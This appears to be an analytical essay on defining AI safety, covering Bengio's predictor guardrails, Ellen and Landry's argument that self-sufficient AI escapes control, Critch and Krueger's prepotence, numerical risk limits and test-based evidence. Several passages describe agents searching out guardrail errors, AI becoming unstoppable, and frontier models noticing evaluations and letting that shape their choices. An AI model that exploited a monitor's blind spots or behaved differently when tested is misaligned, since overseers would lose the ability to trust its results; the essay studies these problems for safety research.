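The argument that C_bad is small relies on *consequence-invariance*, the requirement that training never reward a predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Formally, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The paper proves that such relabellings leave the ideal posterior unchanged.

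One of its examples is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor forecasts the probability of each direction, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A predictor with a goal could therefore steer the number to +5 by forecasting that "up" is more likely whenever the number is lower and "down" whenever it is higher. Scoring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the steering, because every forecast in that range is accurate. But swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at +3 and can't push it at all at zero, which means it can't steer the number to +5 from every position.

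It could still steer the number to zero, because mirroring leaves that goal unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point this out but don't analyse how many useful symmetries a realistic world has. They require invariance only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

Removing rewards for consequences removes the most obvious reason for a predictor to acquire goals. But networks that pursue goals might also happen to predict well, in which case training would favour them by accident. The paper uses C_bad to measure this remaining risk. Whether such accidents are rare is an empirical question, and the paper reports no experiments. It suggests searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores, which could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it.

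Forecasts that change what they predict raise another problem. If a forecast of a 5% chance that a bank will fail keeps depositors calm, and a forecast of 90% makes them withdraw their money, both forecasts can be right. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of a forecast as an intervention and look for values q that satisfy

q = Q(bank fails | the system releases q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If there are several solutions, ordinary program code outside the network chooses between them by published criteria, such as the lower risk of harm. This is a reasonable answer, though it means that the complete system does choose between futures. The authors accept that, since the choice is then in code that people can audit.

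The predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. The proposed system has to explain its answers through statements in plain language and assign a probability to each, and its training score drops if the probabilities are inconsistent. According to the paper, this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. It is enough for a guardrail only if missing knowledge shows up as uncertainty in the answers. If the system confidently estimates a 0.01% probability of harm when the network contains knowledge that the risk is higher, the guardrail approves the action anyway.

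The theorem doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile questions, or interactions between several predictors. It measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by the real world, so it doesn't account for hazards that the data don't reveal. The approach also depends on the assumption that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

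Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed. Those are large changes. The paper lists what the data processing must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train a competitive system from scratch.

### Errors that an agent can look for

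Even a perfectly honest network makes mistakes. The 2025 proposal compares its search for theories to a visually impaired person's search for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. More computing power helps, but nobody can be sure that the system has found every theory. It can at least start with all those that human scientists have proposed.

When the network has found the right theories but calculates their consequences imprecisely, Bengio and colleagues would estimate the size of the error and lower the threshold by that amount. This works for moderate risks but fails when the permitted risk is smaller than the error. If the limit is 0.01% and the network's estimate may be off by 0.1 percentage points, the true risk could be ten times the limit even when the estimate is zero, so no threshold is low enough. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, about one per billion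 flight hours, would require far greater precision.

The 2026 paper argues that, among the questions people happen to ask, the share that the predictor gets confidently wrong shrinks to zero as computing power grows. But an agent trying to get its actions approved will ask different questions. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a million, an agent that can try out ten million of them will find about ten that pass. The 2024 paper listed this as an open problem. It seems the most serious one for a guardrail, because the agents that most need a guardrail are those best able to search for its errors. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which helps but doesn't remove the errors.

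### Who defines H

In the 2024 paper, developers don't have to write down a safety rule, but they need a source of data about what counts as harm, which the paper leaves to future work. In the 2026 paper, the designers choose H, the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that H needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and nobody trains the predictor to avoid it.

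That is a good reply when people use the predictor to answer questions. It is much weaker when the predictor serves as a guardrail for an agent, because the agent can exploit an omission in H just as it could exploit one in a proxy objective.

Considering several readings of H reduces this problem when the designers knew what they meant but expressed it badly. It doesn't help when people disagree about what should count as harm. If half the public thinks a controller may black out a village to save a city and the other half thinks it may not, more data about what people say will only confirm that they disagree. Giving each view a weight of 50% would be a political decision about how much each side counts, although it would look like an estimate of a fact.

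## Safety as keeping the conditions humans need to survive

Nearly everyone would agree that human extinction is a harm, even people who disagree about whether a controller may black out a village to save a city. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety researcher, and his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, define safety as little more than the absence of extinction. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen calls AGI safe if the environmental conditions that its operation changes stay within the range humans need to survive. He describes this as a minimum threshold. It must hold over the "long term", which means forever in theory and "over a thousand years" in practice.

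A later version, *Limits to Control*, which Ellen last edited in July 2025, shortens the practical horizon to "hundreds of years". It also replaces AGI with "fully autonomous AI", meaning any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning and maintaining itself without help from humans or other living things. This excludes systems that people still supply with chips and electricity, which the earlier definition could include.

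Both versions define system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to reach A's goal states. To control an AI's effects on the world, a control system has to detect and model them, simulate where they lead, compare the result with what is acceptable, and correct the difference. If any of these steps fails, the effect goes uncorrected.

### A bound over a thousand years

Let x(t) be the state of the relevant conditions at time t, and R the *survivable range*, the set of conditions in which humans can live. As an outcome bound, the definition becomes

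P(x(t) stays in R for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ellen doesn't set δ. Suppose δ is 1%, T is 1,000 years, and the risk of leaving R is the same every year. The yearly risk r must then satisfy (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99, so r can be at most about 1 in 100,000. If T is 300 years instead, r can be at most about 1 in 30,000.

If T is infinite, any constant yearly risk of disaster breaks the bound, because it eventually adds up to near certainty. The bound can still hold if the risk keeps falling. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 1 in 20,000 and halves every century, the first century contributes 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and the total never exceeds 1%.

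We could not confirm such figures by observation alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a constant yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years of safe operation, and we have only one planet to observe. The evidence would have to come from a model of how AI changes the Earth.

### Choosing the conditions

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists some of the conditions that R would have to cover: oxygen, liquid water, air pressure, temperature, radiation, food that people can digest, and the absence of many poisons. Separate limits on each would not be enough, because the conditions interact. For example, people can survive 45°C much longer in dry air than in humid air.

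The range also depends on equipment. As Critch and Krueger point out, humans can visit the ocean floor and outer space, but only while machines keep them alive. If an AI system made the air unbreathable and housed everyone in sealed cities, conditions would be within R only indoors. Ellen's definition refers to ambient conditions, so this system would presumably fail it. That seems the better reading, since people in the cities would depend on machinery to breathe.

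A more serious gap is that an AI system could kill everyone with drones and leave the air, water and temperature unchanged. That outcome would satisfy a bound on those variables alone. The definition therefore has to count weapons and pathogens among the conditions, or require that some specified number of people remain alive.

### Whose fault is a change in the air?

Ellen's definition covers only changes that AI causes. A bound on all changes would be simpler, but natural hazards could take up much of the allowed probability. Critch and Krueger note that humanity has survived natural hazards for the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of failure on the next trial after n successes as 1/(n + 2), which gives about a 1% chance of natural extinction in the next century and about 9% in the next ten. At that rate, no AI system could meet a 1% bound on the total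 over a thousand years. Using the full human record of roughly 3,000 centuries lowers the estimate to about 0.3% per thousand years, which is still a third of the allowed 1%.

It is hard to say which changes an AI system causes. For example, if one system builds a second, and the second makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether the first brought that about. Critch and Krueger leave the question open, but say that anyone making a scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions has to answer it. In one of their scenarios, Group A runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online and lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and Group A's system finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable. Arguably, neither group is solely responsible.

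We could apply the bound to all AI systems together. Ellen's later definition allows this, because an "assembly of artificial components" can be as large as a whole economy. We would then not need to work out which system caused the harm, but a developer could no longer tell whether a product is safe by examining it alone.

### Survival as a low bar

Machines that kept people alive in cages would meet the bound. One reader of Ellen's work objected that avoiding extinction is far too low a bar because it allows all sorts of dystopias. Ellen answers that we first need to know whether AGI would eventually kill everyone, and only then whether it could satisfy everyone's preferences.

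Ellen and Landry mainly want to prove that no self-sufficient AI can be safe, and a low standard of safety is an advantage for that purpose. If no such system can keep people alive, none can meet a stricter standard that includes keeping them alive. The low standard is a fair objection to using the definition for choosing which systems to build.

Critch and Krueger chose survival for a similar reason. Benefit is much harder to define than survival, but they note that by most definitions, a system that provably benefits all of humanity should preserve our ability to avoid extinction. The definition of survival isn't entirely clear either. They don't say whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained.

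### Unstoppable and unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger's own definitions begin with power. They call an AI system *prepotent* if it meets two conditions:

1. Its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry.
2. No group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try.

A prepotent system is *misaligned*, or *unsurvivable*, if its deployment would create conditions in which the human species can't survive. Such a system doesn't need general intelligence. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think rapid replication might be enough for an AI system too. The other routes they describe are outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, and persuading nations to hand over their resources.

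Under this definition, misalignment depends on a system's results. A prepotent system that kept people alive in misery would not count as misaligned, but a well-meaning one that accidentally poisoned the air would. Christiano's definition, which concerns what the system is trying to do, could classify the first as misaligned and the second as aligned. Critch and Krueger accept that other purposes may call for a different threshold.

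Under Ellen's definition, a system fails when conditions leave the survivable range, whereas under Critch and Krueger's it fails when people lose the ability to prevent their extinction, which may be decades earlier. The earlier moment is more useful to a regulator, who can do nothing after it. A system would be "extinctive" but not unsurvivable if humanity could save itself at every point and never did. Neither definition specifies a value for δ, and Critch and Krueger's doesn't specify a time horizon either.

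"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" argues that humans would probably not survive a prepotent system unless people worked to make it safe. Humans need many specific conditions to survive, and a large transformation of the Earth has many chances to violate one of them. If there are 50 conditions and each has an independent 2% chance of ending up out of range, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

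That argument applies to a prepotent system picked more or less at random, which is not how developers choose systems. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this but decline to estimate how much care would be enough to make such a system safe. Ellen and Landry think no amount would be enough. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that we should expect complex, tightly connected systems to fail, but research on highly reliable organisations suggests that people can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident.

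### Substrate-needs convergence

Their argument is called *substrate-needs convergence*, after the substrate, or material, a system is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that it is impossible in principle to build a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life.

The theory doesn't depend on the AI having dangerous goals. The more familiar worry is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* attributes instrumental convergence to optimisation inside the machinery, and substrate-needs convergence to selection from outside. Parts whose effects happen to keep them in existence will last, whatever the system as a whole was built to do.

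Will Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether he believes it. The steps come down to five premises:

1. The AI is a population of parts that maintain, replace and modify one another without human help.
2. No system can fully sense, model or predict the world, so changes to these parts have effects that the AI doesn't foresee.
3. Some of those effects help the parts that cause them to last, grow or multiply, so such parts become more common.
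4. Holding the AI to its original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
5. The conditions that suit machines are deadly to living things, and machines have the advantage in any competition.

If all five are true, the environment eventually leaves the survivable range even if the AI began with goals that everybody liked.

Premise 1 describes a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. Ellen's example is a company or economy that has automated its entire production, from mines to chips, and no longer needs people to keep it running. The argument doesn't cover systems that still depend on human workers.

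Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and premise 3 is plausible if we understand variation broadly. Selection can act on random errors in code, but also on newly learned code, new arrangements of hardware and new connections between old parts. One of Ellen's analogies is the parasite *Toxoplasma*, a very simple organism that redirects the behaviour of a much more intelligent one. The parasite reproduces in cats. When it infects a rat's brain, the rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, and a cat eats the rat.

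In support of premise 5, Petillo points out that factories make silicon wafers with chemicals and at temperatures that would kill a person. Chips also work without oxygen and over a wider range of pressures than humans can bear. This shows that machines could do well on an Earth that would kill us, but not that they would need one, because today's chip factories keep their deadly conditions indoors.

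### Does control run out?

Several readers, and Ellen himself, consider premise 4 the crux of the argument. Petillo says the control needed differs in kind, not degree, from the control possible, but leaves out the proof.

To see what the premise requires, suppose one in a billion of the AI's parts is a variant that multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest. If the AI does nothing, variants would make up half the population after about 2,100 generations, or about 170 years if the AI replaces its parts monthly. If the AI instead finds and removes 2% of the variants in every generation, their share falls by about 1% per generation. If one normal part in a million also turns into such a variant each generation, variants settle at around 0.01% of the population.

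So new errors can keep appearing without accumulating. For premise 4 to be true, some harmful variants must escape removal for long enough to spread. The premise isn't absurd, because selection favours the variants that are hardest to find, but this doesn't imply that there will always be some that an AI can't find in time.

Petillo supports the premise with a comparison from physics. We can predict the pressure of a gas because the random movements of its molecules average out, but we can't predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another for long, because even the smallest measurement error grows exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI won't be able to foresee the consequences of its actions.

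However, a controller can often keep a system within a range without being able to predict its exact path. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm even though nobody can forecast next month's weather in detail. The survival definition also concerns fairly few conditions, and some of them change slowly. An AI could notice that the oxygen level was falling without tracing every effect of every chip.

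Ellen has two replies to arguments of this kind. First, correction takes time, and an effect may spread too far to correct before the controller responds to a measurement. This is a real danger with a self-replicating machine, for example, but much less so with the oxygen in the atmosphere. His second reply is stronger. The controller is also made of changing parts, so something has to check it, and something else has to check that checker. The argument then depends on whether the part of the AI that protects the oxygen will itself survive selection.

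In *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, Ellen restates the argument at length. One reader responded that redundancy could protect the controller. If three copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a trillion. Ellen agrees that this works for single bits, because there is a reference copy to compare them with. He doubts that it works for newly learned code, which has no reference copy and for which it may be unclear what counts as an error.

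The AI could avoid that problem by keeping its goals in a fixed core and learning only outside it. Ellen argues that constraints strong enough to be reliable would leave the system too rigid to cope with a changing world, so it would never become fully autonomous. Some trade-off like this probably exists. The same reader asked where the limit lies, which matters because the argument fails if a system can be both stable enough to stay safe and flexible enough to maintain itself.

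### For ever, or within 500 years?

Ellen distinguishes two conclusions that are easy to run together. The weaker one, which he calls *uncontainability*, is that nobody can validly guarantee that the probability of extinction stays below any reasonable limit. The stronger one is *convergence*:

P(x(t) stays in R for all t ≤ T) → 0 as T → ∞.

Convergence is a claim about what will happen, whereas uncontainability concerns what people can establish, so a system that never harms anyone could still be uncontainable.

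Convergence on extinction can still satisfy a probability bound over a particular horizon. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 10 million also leads to extinction eventually, but over 1,000 years it adds up to only 0.01%. One reader of *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* remarked that the timescale should be mentioned, because the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable. The reader expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AI so good at limiting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun explodes.

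Petillo replies that the argument doesn't assume infinite time, and Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. Ellen expects it to be much faster than biological evolution because machines start with functions that people have already designed, copy code almost instantly, and produce new hardware in days to months, whereas humans take decades to raise a new generation. The Earth's conditions also suit machines less than they suit us, so he expects machines to change them more.

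These are reasons to expect a faster process, but they don't give a rate. Ellen says that calculating the rate is "above my paygrade" and deserves a separate post. Without a rate, the argument can't show that a system would fail the bound over either of his practical horizons.

Another reader objected that the theory assumes an incompetent superintelligence, one that hasn't put enough effort into monitoring itself. Petillo agrees that the AI wouldn't be competent enough, but says no system could do the task, however many resources it had. That reply is consistent, but it relies entirely on premise 4.

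### Cows, neighbours and parasites

Some readers accept the danger but reject the claim of logical necessity. One offered India's sacred cows as a counterexample. Cows would be a convenient source of meat, but most Hindus have refused for many generations to eat them, so a population can resist a lasting temptation. The same reader suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth alone.

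Ellen replies that a population of machine parts doesn't make decisions as a whole. If some parts leave for space, others will stay because leaving takes a lot of resources, and those that stay are enough to ruin the Earth. He also thinks analogies with human society are misleading, since people depend on one another and on the living world. Petillo similarly argues that human industry damages the environment too, but we suffer if the environment collapses, so we have a reason to stop. A self-sufficient machine economy would have no built-in reason to stop.

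That explains well why the danger may be greater with machines than with people, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could restrain the machines. The reader was right that calling the result a logical necessity makes a plausible scenario harder to take seriously. Ellen himself says that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

Symbiosis is another possible way out, since unrelated organisms have often come to depend on each other. Ellen answers that those partners were all organic and had broadly similar needs, whereas self-sufficient machines would get nothing from us. He says that, in evolutionary terms, humans who constrain an AI for their own benefit would be its parasites, and selection would remove the constraints. A partnership does seem unlikely to last if only one side benefits, but the benefit is one-sided here because premise 1 assumes that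 the machines no longer need people. Developers could reserve some essential task for humans, and the argument would not apply while they did.

### Leake's answer

Tamsin Leake, whose QACI proposal aims to give an AI a goal based on a person's reflection, rejects the idea that selection must determine the outcome. In comments on one of Ellen's essays, Leake argues that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI would see that unlimited growth would kill people and would choose something else. If it were the only powerful AI in the world, conditions on Earth would depend on its decisions, not on selection. If the only way to keep people safe were to shut down itself and every other AI, it would do so.

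Leake argues that a sufficiently aligned AI will try its best to prevent such outcomes, that with enough ability it will succeed, and that people can build an AI that becomes this aligned and capable before it does large, irreversible damage.

Leake also denies that every AI needs a feedback loop of detection and correction, since a QACI system takes only one action. That action would probably create a second AI, which could have enough error correction that its copies would suffer "approximately 0" corruptions before the heat death of the universe.

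Ellen replied that this assumes the ability he disputes. He thinks Leake treats error-correcting code as magic, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims a machine will be safe in all its effects on the planet.

The one-action design avoids Ellen's argument for the first AI, but not for the second, which would have to run the world for a very long time. The second AI would need sensors, repairs and new hardware like any other self-sufficient system. So Leake and Ellen still disagree about premise 4, because they make opposite assumptions about whether enough intelligence makes enough control possible. Leake assumes that it does.

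Leake's point about shutting down is harder to answer. If Landry's reasoning is sound, an aligned superintelligence should be able to follow it, and would then refuse to become self-sufficient. Petillo thinks an AI still inside a laboratory could stop fairly easily by persuading its operators not to continue. It might be too late for one that had already spread across the world, because shutting down would favour whichever parts were hardest to shut down. He adds that an AI that limits itself could lose to a rival that doesn't. These are serious practical obstacles, but they don't establish an impossibility in principle, because they depend on when the AI understands the problem and whether it has competitors.

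Someone who wants to deploy a self-sufficient AI should have to show that the bound holds, not just cast doubt on premise 4. But someone who claims that no such AI can ever be safe needs to prove premise 4.

### The state of the proof

Landry says he has a proof, written in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language. When readers asked to see the proof of premise 4, Ellen compared it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also needed unfamiliar methods, and asked people to spend time on the premises first. A proof that uses new methods can take years to check, but until other people can check this one, it gives them no reason to accept the premise.

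Ellen's circle has tried to put the argument into ordinary mathematics. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who needed about eight hours of conversation with Landry to understand the idea, proposed a toy model. It represents the AI as a function that turns strings of bits into other bits. The function's complexity is the size of the circuit that computes it, and its "hashiness" is how thoroughly it mixes its input. The alignment system is another function, meant to keep the first one's output within a desired set. The aim is to find out how complex and hashy the AI can be before this becomes impossible.

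If a function takes 20 bits and returns the first one, anyone who reads its code can see which inputs give 0. A cryptographic hash mixes the bits so that the only known way to find those inputs is to try all the possible ones, of which there are about a million. With 300 bits, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Ellen says most programs lie somewhere between these extremes. People can work out some of their behaviour in advance, but can discover the rest only by running them.

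The model captures a real limit on prediction, but controlling a function can be easier than predicting it. A controller can wait for the actual input, run the function once, and block the output if it is bad. Hashiness doesn't prevent this. This approach fails if nobody can recognise a bad output, or if the harm consists of effects in the outside world that nobody can test beforehand. A theorem about bit strings would therefore need a model of the world before it could apply to the survivable range. Even then, it would address only uncontainability, and the project left convergence on extinction for later work.

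Petillo has suggested a still simpler model. If x is an AI's capability, its effect on the world is

y = xᵃ − xᵇ,

where a is the rate at which its power to control itself grows and b the rate at which the things it must control grow. If b is greater than a, the effect is positive only while x is below 1. With a = 2 and b = 3, for instance, the benefit peaks at x = 2/3 and turns into a growing harm beyond 1. The formula states the disagreement clearly, but it contains premise 4 as the assumption that b exceeds a, and Petillo says he doesn't know how to prove that.

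In June 2025, researchers met at the University of Louisville for a three-day workshop on limits to control. Speakers included Landry, Sandberg and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that advanced AI may be uncontrollable. Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Landry had hoped to go through his reasoning about timescales with Sandberg there, but Ellen reports that they "got distracted by other things". No one appears to have since proved premise 4 as a theorem in standard notation. Landry also relies on Rice's theorem, a general limit on what programs can determine about other programs.

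In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. He expects selection to make some misalignment inevitable and to erode human power, but rejects the view that any amount of misalignment means doom. He also notes that pursuing power to an extreme can reduce an AI's fitness, which counts against the assumption that selection always rewards more growth. Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, which examines how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI.

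*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) comes closer to Ellen's conclusion, but with a different argument. It argues that general intelligence hasn't yet proved its value over evolutionary timescales and may be a liability, which even a well-aligned AGI would inherit. On that view, intelligence is dangerous whatever it is made of, so an AGI built from living cells would be no safer. Ellen, by contrast, thinks substrate-needs convergence would apply little, if at all, to such an AGI.

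## Numerical risk limits and the evidence needed to meet them

Ellen leaves δ open, and Soares set his at 50%. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have been choosing such values for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of a harm.

The best-known threshold comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this limit on a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused around a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft could have about a hundred types of catastrophic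 fault and divided this rate equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each type of fault, and the total for a whole aircraft can be a hundred times higher.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has two figures for the yearly risk of an accident at a nuclear site that kills a hundred people or more. The risk should not exceed one in 100,000, and the objective is one in 10 million. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

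Regulators can extend such a limit to accidents of other sizes with a societal risk curve, also called an F/N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A typical limit has the form

F(N) ≤ k/Nᵃ.

With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a = 2, which the Netherlands has used for industrial sites, it must be a hundred times rarer, because people may mind one accident with a thousand deaths more than a thousand accidents with one. Starting from the British limit for a hundred deaths, the two rules give these yearly limits:

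| Deaths | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰ |

No regulator drew these curves with human extinction in mind, so the bottom row stretches them a long way.

### Limits proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power. If one in 10 million per year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, he says, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about one in a thousand, presumably per year. The same article gives estimates of catastrophe from the heads of Google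 and Anthropic of 10% and 25%. These roughly match that annual risk only if we spread them over a century or two.

Russell starts from a figure for a nuclear meltdown that is a thousand times stricter than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core, which is one in 10,000 per year. (A damaged core usually stays inside its containment building.) His limit for extinction, one in 100 million per year, is 80,000 times the frequency that the a = 1 rule for F/N curves allows for eight billion deaths. Analogies with other industries can therefore support a huge range of limits, depending on the industry and the curve, but all of them are far below the risks that AI executives themselves report.

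Russell has also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which amounts to asking for something like an F/N curve.

Max Tegmark has emphasized calculating the risk more than setting a limit. In a 2025 interview with The Guardian, he said that companies building superintelligence should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it, and that feeling good about the answer isn't enough. The constant is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb when some colleagues feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. That one-off risk equals the total risk over 300 years at Russell's looser limit.

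Compton's colleagues could at least compare the energy a nuclear reaction would release with the energy the air would lose. Nobody has equations for such a comparison with a superintelligence, so Tegmark's calculation would rest mostly on judgement.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition would therefore exclude accidental deaths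 caused by a supervised model, however many there were.

The law sets no value for δ. It uses the standard "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability, and it requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe their own thresholds.

The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* more loosely. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market (through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example), and be able to spread at scale. A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance lists four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each, but they may do so in words. They also decide for themselves what level of risk is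 acceptable, mainly by defining tiers of capability. The code requires them to include a safety margin in that decision to allow for the limits of their assessments (Apollo Research, 2026), but without a number it is hard to tell how wide the margin is.

### How laboratories state risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability limits used in aviation and nuclear power with the *capability thresholds* that AI developers use. A typical threshold is that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both built their safety frameworks around such thresholds. The thresholds determine when a company must add safeguards, but the risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would fail.

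Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further and assesses the risk itself, but it states its main claims in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Readers can't combine these claims without supplying their own numbers. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, the chance is 0.1% × 20%, or 0.02%, which is a hundred times lower. Other institutions define "very unlikely" differently. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it covers anything up to 10%, and for US intelligence analysts it means 5% to 20%. Anthropic may well mean something much smaller, but the phrase doesn't ordinarily mean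 anything close to one in 100 million.

Executives are more willing to give numbers than their companies are. Amodei's 25% and Pichai's 10% are personal estimates, and nobody could check how they arrived at them. But a verbal rating can be as honest as a number. If the evidence can't distinguish 0.1% from 5%, a figure of 1.3% would give a false impression of precision. It would be better to publish a range, which readers could compare with a limit.

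### Three billion trials

Testing alone can't show that a system meets a very low limit. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, p could still be as high as one in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. If a trial is an hour of flight, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 in constant flight would need about 34 years. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

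Aircraft engineers measure how often components fail and design the aircraft so that it crashes only if several fail together. If two independent pumps each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so engineers also look for shared causes, such as a single pipe that supplies both pumps. For software, they require the most critical code to go through the most demanding development and review, rather than calculating a failure probability and comparing it with a numerical limit.

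AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft engineers. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day would complete three billion in three days. But such a chatbot is already in use, so the public is taking part in the test. Those conversations also would not establish an upper bound on the chance of a disaster that takes months to develop or that only a future user will request.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. Random oversights weaken the bound only modestly. If testers miss half of all failures, for example, it becomes 6/n. A system that behaves differently because it is being tested is a much more serious problem.

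### Tests that the model recognises

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published evidence that this assumption is failing. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

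Suppose, pessimistically, that a model shows no dangerous behaviour whenever it identifies a run as a possible test. Then only the other 4% of runs can reveal failures, and the bound becomes 3/(0.04n), or 75/n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, developers could claim a failure rate below 0.75%, not 0.03%. Even 0.75% is optimistic, because the runs that a model doesn't identify as possible tests are probably unusual in other ways. If the model identifies every run as a possible test, no number of runs without a failure can bound its failure rate in situations it doesn't identify that way.

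The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 misled anyone, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, after which a judge scored the transcripts. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

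Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty. According to the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which Ivanov quotes, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of the model. But its outputs referred to the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo didn't treat the result as much evidence.

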